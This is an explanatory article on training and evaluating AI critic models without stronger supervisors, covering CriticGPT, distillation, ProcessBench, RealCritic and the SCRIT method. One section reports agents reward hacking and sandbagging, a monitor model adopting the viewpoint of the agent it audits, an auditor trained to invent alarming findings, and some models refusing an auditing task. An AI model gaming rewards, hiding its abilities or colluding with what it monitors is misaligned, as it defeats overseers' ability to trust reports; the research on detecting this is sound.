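# Training AI critic models without stronger supervisors or long reinforcement learning runs

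## What a critic model does and how critics are usually trained

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, then writes an assessment of the answer, called a critique. Each critique contains a verdict to accept or reject the answer. A complete critique also locates and explains the flaw, and sometimes corrects it. The model that produced the answer is the generator, and one model can fill both roles under different instructions. Developers use critics to help people check AI output, to guide a generator as it revises its work, and to provide a training signal. Most critics have learned from critiques written by human experts or a more capable model, or through long runs of reinforcement learning. Newer research looks for ways to train critics without any of these.

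### A coat at 200 euros

A small arithmetic problem shows what a critique can get right and wrong. A shop sells a coat for 200 euros, raises the price by 10 percent, then cuts the new price by 10 percent. What does the coat cost now? A generator answers in two steps. In step 1, it calculates that 10 percent of 200 is 20, so the price rises to 220. In step 2, it says that the cut takes off the same 20, so the coat costs 200.

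Suppose a critic replies that both steps are sound because a rise and a fall of the same percentage cancel out. The reply looks like a review, but the critic hasn't checked the steps. Researchers call this rubber-stamping. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports it in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a capable openly available model, when the model was asked to judge mathematical solutions without a correct solution for comparison.

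Another critic is right to reject the answer but gives a wrong reason, that 10 percent of 200 is 10 and the price should have risen to 210. A generator that revised its answer to match this critique would introduce an error into its only correct step. A full critique rejects the answer, identifies step 2 as the first error, explains that the second 10 percent is taken off 220 and so is 22, and gives the correct price, 198.

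Tang and colleagues define a critique as a triple (**e**, *l*, *t*), where **e** is a series of comments on the steps, *l* is a conclusion and *t* is a corrected solution. The conclusion is a pair (*y*, *j*), where *y* is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a flawed one, and *j* is the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. For the coat, the full critique concludes (0, 2) and its correction ends in 198. The critique with the wrong reason concludes (0, 1), so anyone who checks only *y* will give both critiques the same mark.

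This also distinguishes a critic from a reward model. A plain, scalar reward model reads an answer and returns a number without explaining it. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a hybrid, the generative reward model, which writes a comparison of two answers before naming the better one. Developers typically train these models by rewarding the right choice. With only two choices, a model can pick correctly even when its comparison is bad, and training then reinforces the bad comparison along with the choice.

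The word "verifier" is used less consistently. It often means a model that gives only a verdict, but the verifier in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) also gives written feedback, which makes it a critic. Wu and Raghunathan point out that knowing the right final answer can teach a model to recognise a wrong solution without teaching it to find the missed boundary case or the misapplied lemma. In one experiment, they told a generator truthfully whether each of its attempts at hard mathematics problems was right. For wrong attempts, they added either a bare notice that the solution appeared to be incorrect or feedback from a model with no training as a critic. By the last round of revision, the share of problems solved was 5.2 percentage points higher with the feedback than with the notice. Even mediocre explanations can therefore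 help a generator more than a verdict alone, though scoring how much they help is a separate problem.

### Imitation, distillation and reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts those probabilities. Three training methods matter for critics.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The developer shows the model the coat problem, the flawed solution and a good critique from some outside source, then adjusts the model to make each token of that critique more likely. Every token provides a training signal. But the model can only be as good as the examples, and somebody has to write them.

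In distillation, a student model learns to match the outputs of another model, the teacher, either by copying the teacher's text or by matching its probabilities for each next token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares learning from a teacher's texts to watching a grandmaster play chess. The moves are excellent, but they occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. Researchers call training on the teacher's texts off-policy. In the on-policy variant, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token, much as a coach might comment on every move of the student's own game.

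Reinforcement learning trains the critic without examples. The model writes several critiques of the coat solution, a procedure scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the chess comparison, this is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. Each critique gets a single score, whatever its length. If the score depends only on the verdict, the critic that rejected the coat solution because of an imaginary 210 euros gets the full score. When the scores come from people, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank outputs, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the reward model then scores the many thousands of outputs that training requires.

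Reinforcement learning runs tend to be long because each training episode provides so little information. Thinking Machines cites figures that the Qwen3 team reported for mathematical problem solving. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) and brought a model to 67.6 percent on AIME'24, a set of competition problems. On-policy distillation from a teacher took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4 percent. These results are not about critics, but they illustrate the difficulty of training without a teacher, which here took about ten times as many GPU hours.

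### Learning from human critiques

Two OpenAI projects established the usual way to train critics. In the earlier one, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on critiques written by paid annotators. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. One passage was a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary of its setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

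Annotators produced the data in rounds, starting by writing summaries. Once a model had learned to write summaries, they marked which of the model's summaries had flaws, wrote critiques and drafted improved versions. They then judged critiques written by the model. The released dataset contains tens of thousands of these human contributions.

To test whether the resulting critic was useful, the researchers asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model. The assisted group found about 50 percent more faults. In model-written summaries, unassisted people found at least one fault 54 percent of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted people found at least one 78 percent of the time and gave an average of 4.9.

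To check that assisted readers were finding real faults and not just believing plausible complaints, the researchers had annotators write some summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Readers assisted by the model's critiques found the flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for unassisted readers. The annotators who planted the flaws also judged the other complaints about their summaries, and accepted 71 percent of those from assisted readers and 73 percent of those from unassisted readers. The help seems to have been real but modest, since most of the additional faults assisted readers found were minor omissions, and annotators still rated the model's critiques well below human ones for helpfulness.

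Saunders and colleagues then asked how much of what a model can recognise it can also put into words. They compared three abilities on one scale. The baseline was the average quality of the answers the model generated. To measure recognition, they had the model produce two answers and keep the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw, a role they call the discriminator. To measure articulation, they had the model write a critique of each answer and a human judge how serious the fault in each critique was. The answer with the less serious fault won. If the discriminator picks better answers than the critiques do, the model seems to detect flaws that it does not express. Such a model would rate the coat solution as probably wrong but fail to mention that the second 10 percent applies to 220.

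Both ways of choosing gave better answers than the average, except where a model could not do the task at all. Choosing with the discriminator worked better than choosing with critiques on summaries and a kind of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, the gap between the two stayed roughly constant as models grew. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into words.

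This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers note that a discriminator can pick well for reasons unrelated to any particular flaw, such as recognising the style of an annotator who tends to write poor summaries. A human also checked the critiques, which gave the model a little outside help with articulating flaws that it lacked when recognising them. The gap is best read as a warning that a model may judge well and still explain its judgments poorly.

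### CriticGPT

The summaries were too easy to be a serious test because people could evaluate one in about ten minutes at most, which left little for a critic to add. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) switched to program code and replaced pure imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their critic, CriticGPT, started from a GPT-4-family model and reviewed code that ChatGPT had written for real requests.

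In their procedure, a contractor edits a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then describes the bug as though a reviewer had just caught it. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, which pushes contractors towards harder bugs. Next, the same contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learns from these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well with the reward model. When the critic is used, a search procedure samples 28 partial or complete critiques and keeps the best. A setting controls the tradeoff between listing more problems and raising fewer false alarms.

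Inserting bugs solves a problem with ranking. Someone who looks at unfamiliar code and two critiques of it may have no idea which is right, and contractors did often disagree about such pairs. Someone who has just planted a bug knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention. When the researchers left the altered code out of training, the critics came out much worse. (Later researchers have handed the planting of errors over to models.)

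On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80 percent of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 percent of the time. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because inserted bugs differ in kind from the mistakes models make by themselves, and most of the training data contained inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about thirty times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT at catching inserted bugs.

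The critic was also useful beyond code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a first annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second annotator who saw the critique gave a substantially lower rating in 24 percent of cases. Second annotators who saw no critique lowered the rating of such examples only 6 percent of the time.

CriticGPT's main weakness was reporting bugs that didn't exist. It made these false reports, along with trivial complaints, far more often than human reviewers did, although less often than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT made them less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than unassisted people. Other contractors preferred the joint critiques to those of unassisted people 60 percent of the time. In one experiment, an early version of the critic did not help contractors identify which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest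 problem passed the tests.

The project also complicates the earlier finding about unspoken knowledge. McAleese's team trained discriminators to tell altered code from unaltered code, then examined the 10 percent of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54 percent of those cases. A model can evidently describe a flaw that a discriminator of the same family misses, so the discriminator is a poor measure of all the flaws the model can detect.

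In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI announced that it would start bringing models like CriticGPT into its human trainers' work. But *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The code reviewer that OpenAI did deploy can run programs and consult a whole code base, and its developers tuned it to raise fewer false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

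### Borrowing critiques from a stronger model

Many research groups cannot pay for months of expert annotation, and they have generally turned to distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's critiques. Earlier datasets had mostly taken their critiques from GPT-4 alone, so a student also picked up GPT-4's mistakes. MultiCritique, introduced by Lan, Zhang and colleagues in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (2024), tried to reduce those mistakes by having four models, including GPT-4, criticise each answer independently. GPT-4 then sorted every complaint into one of seven quality categories, removed or corrected the faulty ones and merged the rest into a single critique. This produced 32,100 training examples. A reinforcement learning stage followed, using pairs of better and worse critiques instead of human rankings. Lan's team kept a pair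 only if the critique judged better also led other models to better revisions.

CriticBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and it reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 24.71 to 75.15 after fine-tuning and to 75.66 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 scored 78.75. Much of the student's gain is due to its low starting score, since Llama3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored 70.71 with no training as a critic.

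In the same experiments, the student nearly caught up with GPT-4 on verdicts but remained well behind on explanations. When GPT-4 graded the text of the critiques from 1 to 10, the student's score rose from 3.73 to 6.07, while GPT-4 scored 7.90. Combining critiques from four teachers helped only a little more than using GPT-4, the strongest teacher, alone. In a separate comparison, students trained on the combined critiques scored 5.17 on this measure, and those trained on GPT-4's critiques alone scored 5.07.

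### What counts as doing without

Training a critic without stronger supervisors excludes critiques that human experts write or grade, which rules out the methods of both OpenAI projects. It also excludes critiques that a more capable model writes or grades, which rules out MultiCritique's method. The aim of avoiding long reinforcement learning runs applies only to the critic. The generator may already have had any amount of reinforcement learning, and a short run for the critic is allowed, though nobody has defined how long a run must be to count as long.

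Developers may still use a good deal of outside help. For the coat problem, they might have an answer key with the entry 198, a reference solution (a worked solution that reaches the right answer, such as 220, then 22 off, then 198), or a short program that multiplies 200 by 1.1 and by 0.9. These all provide information about the task, but none contains a critique or identifies this generator's mistake in step 2. Tang and colleagues make the same distinction. They show their model reference solutions, but no correct critiques, while it writes the critiques that later serve as training data. They leave the reference solutions out of the training inputs, and the finished critic works without them.

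An answer key is arguably a form of human supervision too, since someone had to solve the problem, but it can be reused. One key works for every wrong solution that any generator produces, whereas a human critique fits only the solution it was written for. Many problems have no answer key, though, and even for code the supply is limited. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of how to train models that check code, describes self-contained programs with accompanying tests as scarce, and notes that automatically generated tests often leave parts of a program's behaviour unexamined.

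### Why supervisors run out

Tang and colleagues give three reasons for wanting to do without stronger supervisors, and they are not equally strong.

The supervisor's ability limits the quality of a critic's critiques. This is nearly a strict limit for critics trained by imitation. Saunders and colleagues said their fine-tuned model was unlikely to write a critique that no annotator would have written, and the MultiCritique student stayed below GPT-4. The limit is higher for reinforcement learning. CriticGPT outperformed the contractors who trained it, since recognising a good critique is easier than writing one, especially for someone who knows where the bug is. But the contractors still had to recognise good critiques, and they will eventually be unable to as the code gets harder and there is no planted bug to check against.

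Cost is the most straightforward reason. Fifty minutes of an experienced programmer's time for one critique is expensive, and collecting the data for CriticGPT took several months. Human critiques are still expensive. In *EnGRICH*, from late 2026, Li and colleagues had them for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training examples and designed their method to get as much use from them as possible. They also used a large commercial model to turn the human critiques into checklists, so the project relied on both of the traditional sources.

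The last reason is the only one that money cannot address. Whoever trains the most capable model has no better model to distil from, and if that model also surpasses the available experts, no stronger supervisor is left to write the critiques. In that case, training critics overlaps with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where they may outperform their supervisors.

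Models well below the frontier can also lack a suitable teacher. *K-OPSD* (2026) describes training models to read architectural and engineering drawings. Much larger general models exist, but its developers found no larger model built for such drawings and ruled out distillation from an outside model as impractical. They did have a program that could check whether an answer was correct.

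## How the quality of a critique is measured

Developers who train a critic without a stronger supervisor can test it by comparing its verdicts with an answer key, comparing the errors it reports with errors that experts have located, asking people which critiques they prefer, or checking whether answers improve when revised using its critiques. A critic can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

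### Verdict accuracy

Verdict accuracy is the share of answers that a critic rightly accepts or rejects. An answer key is usually enough to calculate it, but the measure ignores everything else in the critique. To estimate how much this matters, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticise solutions to 100 mathematics problems and asked graduate students in science and engineering to examine the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3 percent of cases. In 26.0 percent of all cases, or nearly a third of those with a correct verdict, the verdict was right but the critique was poor, because it missed the real error in a flawed solution or reported an error in a sound one.

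Scoring a critic with an answer key can also give the wrong result, since a solution may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check model-written solutions with correct final answers. The experts found errors in 3.5 percent of those for grade-school problems and 51.8 percent of those for the hardest set of olympiad problems. A critic that rejects one of these flawed solutions is right, but its verdict will be marked wrong under the answer key. The solutions came from models available in 2024, so the proportions may differ for newer models.

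### Finding the first wrong step

Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench test requires a critic to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve models. Only the first error counts because later steps may follow validly from a wrong number, and it is debatable whether those steps are wrong. In the coat problem, the critic that cited a nonexistent price of 210 euros would fail because it wrongly marks step 1 as the first error.

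Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics located the errors using reference solutions. Three annotators examined each solution, and the researchers added up to two more if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded the solution if no three annotators agreed, which happened about 30 percent of the time. The benchmark may therefore leave out some of the problems that are hardest to judge.

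The score is the error-location F1. If *a* is the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* is its accuracy on correct ones, then

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

F1 is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, and it is closer to the lower of the two. A critic that approves everything scores 100 percent on correct solutions and 0 percent on flawed ones, so its F1 is 0, although the ordinary average would be 50 percent. A critic that scores 90 percent on one kind and 60 percent on the other has an F1 of 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.72. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. CriticBench's F1 combines different quantities, so its scores are not comparable with these.

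The table shows five models' results on the ProcessBench problems from OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems. All figures except F1 are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 2.1 | 99.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 38.7 | 92.6 | 54.6 |
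| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4 | 54.6 | 57.8 |
| o1-mini | 80.2 | 95.6 | 87.2 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepts almost every solution, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct objects to almost every one. F1 penalises both faults but doesn't distinguish between them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview also have similar F1 scores, although the first misses most errors and rarely objects to a sound solution, while the second finds many more errors but objects to nearly half of the sound solutions. Which is the better critic depends on how much harm a missed error and a false alarm each do.

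Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Zheng and colleagues let the open models respond eight times to each solution and took the most common response. When QwQ-32B-Preview had only one attempt, its F1 on these problems fell from 57.8 to 34.6.

Explanations do not affect the score, so a critic could name step 2 of the coat solution for an absurd reason and still get full marks. The same test works for process reward models, which rate each step of a solution without giving explanations.

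In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average score across the four ProcessBench problem sets, at 87.9. QwQ-32B-Preview was the best open model at 71.5, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. None of these models was trained specifically as a critic. The leading models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics, so 87.9 is best treated as a lower bound on what they can score. A small trained critic that scores between 60 and 70 is roughly level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

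Researchers still use the benchmark to compare small models. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a process reward model trained on many labelled steps got the highest overall score. A model trained on pseudo-labels, which are estimates used in place of real labels, scored very low. Labels for individual steps evidently still help a great deal on this test.

### When flaws are rare

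F1 gives equal weight to flawed and correct answers, but flaws may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose a developer runs a critic on 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are flawed. If the critic flags 90 percent of the flawed outputs and 10 percent of the correct ones, it flags 18 flawed outputs and 98 correct ones, so fewer than one in six flagged outputs is flawed.

If this critic also located each flaw it caught, its F1 would be 0.90, a little above o1-mini's average. Verdict accuracy is even less useful here, because the critic gets 900 of the 1,000 verdicts right, while a critic that approved everything would get 980 right.

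*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well several models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, could judge from AI agents' logs whether the agents had misbehaved. Human reviewers had labelled the logs for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and around 80 percent of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

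At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 logs contained sandbagging, an auditor would raise 65 alarms, of which 16 would be real, and would miss the other four cases. An auditor set to catch more of them would raise more false alarms. Hall and Thompson concluded that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but do not look feasible for catching nearly every case.

The results are harder to extend to ordinary critics for two reasons. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, since researchers had instructed a model to sabotage its work and then edited the instructions out of its recorded reasoning. The results also exclude the newer Claude models Fable 5 and Opus 5, because they refused the task as Hall and Thompson worded it.

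Rubber-stamping persists in recent models. Hall and Thompson quote METR's report on a hacking incident that left about 1,300 agent transcripts to review. METR used AI models to read them and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was supposed to be examining.

Tests that contain only flawed cases would miss a critic's tendency to report problems that don't exist, and training only on flawed cases can make that tendency worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for each investigation separately, and it learned to invent alarming findings. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but they still had to include harmless targets in training to keep false alarms low.

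### Human preference

People can also compare two critiques of the same answer without knowing where each came from. The contractors who preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers compared them this way. They could consider whether an explanation was clear and whether it addressed the most serious problem, which verdict accuracy and F1 don't measure. But a preference is only relative, so a critic can win most of its comparisons just because the other critiques are worse.

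Measuring critiques by human preference also requires judges who can tell whether a complaint is true. The ProcessBench experts had reference solutions and only had to locate an error, but they often disagreed. Among the flawed solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on 66.7 percent of those for grade-school problems and 47.8 percent of those for the hardest set. People with less expertise or no reference solution would presumably find it even harder to choose between two plausible critiques.

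Even a sound judgment of a critique's quality may not predict whether the critique will help. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested this on writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, with a language model as the judge. When they replaced smaller critics with larger ones and kept the draft and the reviser the same, the judge consistently rated the larger critics' critiques higher, but on average the revised texts were hardly any better. Using a larger reviser with the same critique improved the texts substantially more.

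### Correction accuracy

Correction accuracy is how often an answer is right after it has been revised using the critique. It is the main measure in RealCritic, which contains 2,093 solutions to mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. By this measure, the critic that made up a price of 210 euros fails, even though its verdict was correct.

About half of the solutions in RealCritic are already correct, so a critic that approves everything scores about 50 percent. In early 2025, o1-mini scored 65.6 percent, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 57.2 and GPT-4o 55.1, which are modest results against that baseline. As with ProcessBench, newer models should do much better. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 26.8 percent, so it spoiled far more correct answers than it repaired wrong ones. In a separate test that contained only flawed solutions, where approving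 everything scores zero, the same model corrected 39.7 percent on average.

The researchers also had six models criticise and revise their own answers. Average scores fell for five of them. o1-mini's rose from 59.3 to 62.6 percent, though some of its largest gains came where its first attempts had been unusually poor. On college mathematics, for example, it started at 20.1 percent, while every other model started above 40.

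Correction accuracy depends on the reviser as well as the critic. The critic's score is too high if a capable reviser ignores a useless critique and solves the problem correctly on its own, and too low if a weak reviser can't carry out good advice. The risk of an inflated score is especially high in RealCritic because the same model writes the critique and the correction together. Tang and colleagues worded their instructions to discourage models from solving the problem again. In a manual check of 100 outputs, 98 percent met the requirements for how a critique and correction should proceed. That is reassuring about the form of the outputs, but a model can write a critique first and still not use it. Changing only the critique would directly test whether the correction depends on it.

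### Separating the critic from the reviser

Kim and colleagues tested a critic they had trained with TAISCORE, a reward for critiques that the generator follows and that improve the part they criticise. They gave one reviser the same drafts and varied only the feedback. The automatic evaluator of WritingBench, a benchmark for writing tasks, gave the drafts an average score of 72.33 before revision.

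Revising drafts without a critique raised the score by 0.97 points, and revising them with a generic critique raised it by 1.01. Critiques from the trained critic raised the score by 2.78 when each was paired with the draft it was written for, but by only 0.55 when the researchers shuffled them so that each draft came with a critique meant for another.

The content of the critiques clearly mattered, but about a third of the total gain would have come from a second attempt without any advice. That share was about two thirds for gpt-oss-120B, a much larger general-purpose model that the researchers also tried as a critic. Revisions based on its critiques gained 1.49 points, compared with 0.97 when the reviser worked alone.

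*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) measured the other source of confusion, a reviser that cannot carry out good advice, in the correction of AI-generated images. A critic compares an image with the request behind it and writes an instruction, such as "add two more handbags", and a separate model edits the image. The GenEval benchmark stores each request's requirements and uses an object detector to identify which ones an image violates. The researchers used these records to produce a correct instruction for nearly every failed image, then gave it to the same editor that had followed the critic's instructions.

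For images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the GenEval score was 72.0 percent before correction, 74.1 percent with an untrained critic's instructions and 81.2 percent with correct instructions. The untrained critic therefore achieved less than a quarter of the gain that correct instructions produced with the same editor. Because even correct instructions left 435 of 644 failed images unrepaired, a perfect critic would look mediocre if judged by the final score alone.

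With an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers also tried a generic instruction to make the image fit the request. This instruction repaired 246 images but spoiled 63 good ones, while the critic's instructions repaired 226 and spoiled 23. The critic helped mainly because it left most good images alone. It was much worse at diagnosing errors, and identified both the right kind of error and the right object in only 39 percent of the failed images.

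Some repairs also happen by chance. In a sample of 600 images, regenerating each failed image once from a new random starting point fixed 16 percent of the failures, while editing with correct instructions fixed 37 percent. The two methods did about equally well on requests for a particular number of objects.

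## Training on the model's own critiques with the help of a known answer

The cheapest way to get training critiques is to have the model write them itself. A developer can have it criticise many thousands of solutions, then fine-tune it on those critiques. Tang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the gains soon levelled off. Correction accuracy rose from 53.0 percent to about 55.1, and the F1 score for locating errors rose from 37.8 to only 38.7. The model tended to approve flawed solutions, and fine-tuning on such critiques mostly makes a model repeat its existing behaviour.

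### Why unaided self-criticism teaches little

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models can become less accurate when they review their own answers. They asked models to solve a problem, review the solution, and answer again using the review. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9 percent to 74.7 after two reviews, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5 to 89.0. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a single review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 percent to 38.1. Many of the wrong options in that test look plausible, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model to switch answers.

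GPT-3.5 kept its original GSM8K answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a correct one into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang's team tried several wordings of the prompt on other models, and accuracy still fell. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Earlier researchers had reported that self-correction worked, but they had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.3 percent. The key only kept the model from changing answers that were already right, without showing it where its mistakes were. Nobody has such a key when using a model on new problems, so the result is weak evidence about how well self-correction works in practice, though it does illustrate how much a little outside information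 can help.

The models in these experiments are now very old. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several more recent open-weight models. The models often corrected the errors as they continued, but this is a different task from criticising a finished solution. In the RealCritic tests of early 2025, five of six models still did worse on average after criticising and revising their own answers.

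A developer who has the correct answers can use them to get better critiques in two ways. The developer can show the model a correct solution before it writes its critique, or the model can write unaided while the developer discards critiques that disagree with the answer key. Showing the solution changes what the model writes, while filtering only selects from what it would have written and so can't supply a kind of critique the model never produces.

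### Showing the model a correct solution

Tang's team developed SCRIT (Self-evolving CRITic), which shows the critic a correct solution. They started from 452,000 mathematics problems with known answers and had seven other models each write one solution to every problem. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model they would later train as the critic, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. The team kept only problems with at least one correct and one flawed solution, and limited the number of solutions from any one model. This left 665,000 solutions, half of them flawed.

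They then paired each flawed solution with a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem as a reference. They also paired each correct solution with a different correct one, which gives the model practice at approving sound work that doesn't match the reference line by line.

With both solutions in view, the model writes its critique in four stages:

1. It analyses the reference solution, noting the main concepts, the critical steps and the likely pitfalls.
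2. It goes through the other solution step by step and stops at the first error.
3. It gives a verdict and the number of the first wrong step.
4. It writes a correction that keeps the steps before the error and finishes the solution properly.

When analysing a reference for the coat problem, the model would note that the second 10 percent applies to the new price. It needs this fact to object to step 2. Tang's team call a model that works this way a contrastive critic.

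A model that can see the right answer may still write a bad critique. Sometimes it approves every step, then abruptly rejects the final answer because it doesn't match the reference. It might accept the subtraction of 20 euros from 220, for example, and then announce that the coat should cost 198. To remove such critiques, the researchers take the correction out of each critique and have the same model criticise it like any other solution, this time without a reference. The test is

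*v*(*c*) = 1 if *g*(*p*, *t*) = (1, −1), and 0 otherwise.

Here *p* is the problem, *t* is the correction in critique *c*, and *g* is the conclusion the model reaches on its own. The pair (1, −1) means that the solution is correct and has no wrong step. Only critiques with *v*(*c*) = 1 go into the training data. The formula doesn't use the answer key, so each correction is judged by a model known to approve work uncritically.

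The critique and validation stages produced usable critiques for only 342,000 of the 665,000 solutions, or 51.4 percent. The pass rate was 91.8 percent for GSM8K problems, 27.1 percent for olympiad problems, and 15.5 percent for problems on which the seven models had all given different answers. The method therefore yields the fewest examples on the problems where a better critic would be most useful.

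Tang's team balanced sound and flawed solutions, which left 170,000 training examples. The input of each example is only the problem and the solution under review, and the target is the comments, the conclusion and the correction. *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that the analysis of the reference was left out because the finished critic will have no reference to analyse. The model thus learns to write critiques without the reference that it first needed to write them. Fine-tuning took several hours on 32 GPUs.

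### How much SCRIT improved the critic

The table gives average scores before and after training, with OpenAI's o1-mini for comparison. The figures for correction accuracy are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction accuracy, flawed solutions only | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Correction accuracy, sound and flawed solutions | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
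| Correction accuracy, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's own solutions | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| F1 for locating and correcting errors | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

SCRIT raised the critic's score by 10.3 points when every solution was flawed and by 4.4 points when about half were correct. A 10.3-point gain on the flawed half alone would have raised the mixed score by about 5.2 points. If the flawed solutions in the two tests are similar, SCRIT made the critic better at fixing flawed solutions but no better at leaving correct ones unchanged.

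The gain was only 1.2 points on the model's own solutions, the test that matters most to a developer whose best model has no other critic. Most of that gain came from one of the eight problem sets, a collection of science and technology questions called MMLU-STEM, where accuracy rose from 59.6 to 67.5 percent. The average gain on the other seven sets was about 0.2 points. There may have been little room to improve, since o1-mini reached only 65.8 percent on the same solutions. The training data may also have been a poor match, because all the errors in it came from other models.

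The F1 scores are not comparable with ordinary ProcessBench scores because Tang and colleagues changed the scoring rules. They accept a step next to the one that human annotators marked, since it is often debatable where an error begins. They also require the critic to correct the error properly, because they found that some critics identified the right step without understanding the mistake. In a problem about handshakes, one critic correctly picked out step 2 but then changed the total to 22, when the answer was 12. The revised test is much harder, and o1-mini's score on olympiad problems falls from 87.2 to 53.0. SCRIT improved the critic by 7 to 11.3 points on all four ProcessBench sets, but only from 23.7 to 24.6 on PRM800K, another collection with human-labelled steps.

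The reference solution seems to account for most of the improvement. The researchers gave three kinds of critic the same problems and solutions, then trained on the critiques each produced. With 10,000 examples from the contrastive critic, correction accuracy averaged 56.8 percent across the three scenarios and F1 was 40.2; with 170,000, they rose to 58.3 percent and about 45. With examples from the direct critic, which had no reference solution, the scores levelled off at 55.1 percent and 38.7. Training on errors that the model had inserted into correct solutions lowered correction accuracy to 49.0 percent, below the untrained model's 53.0, because the inserted errors were too simple and repetitive.

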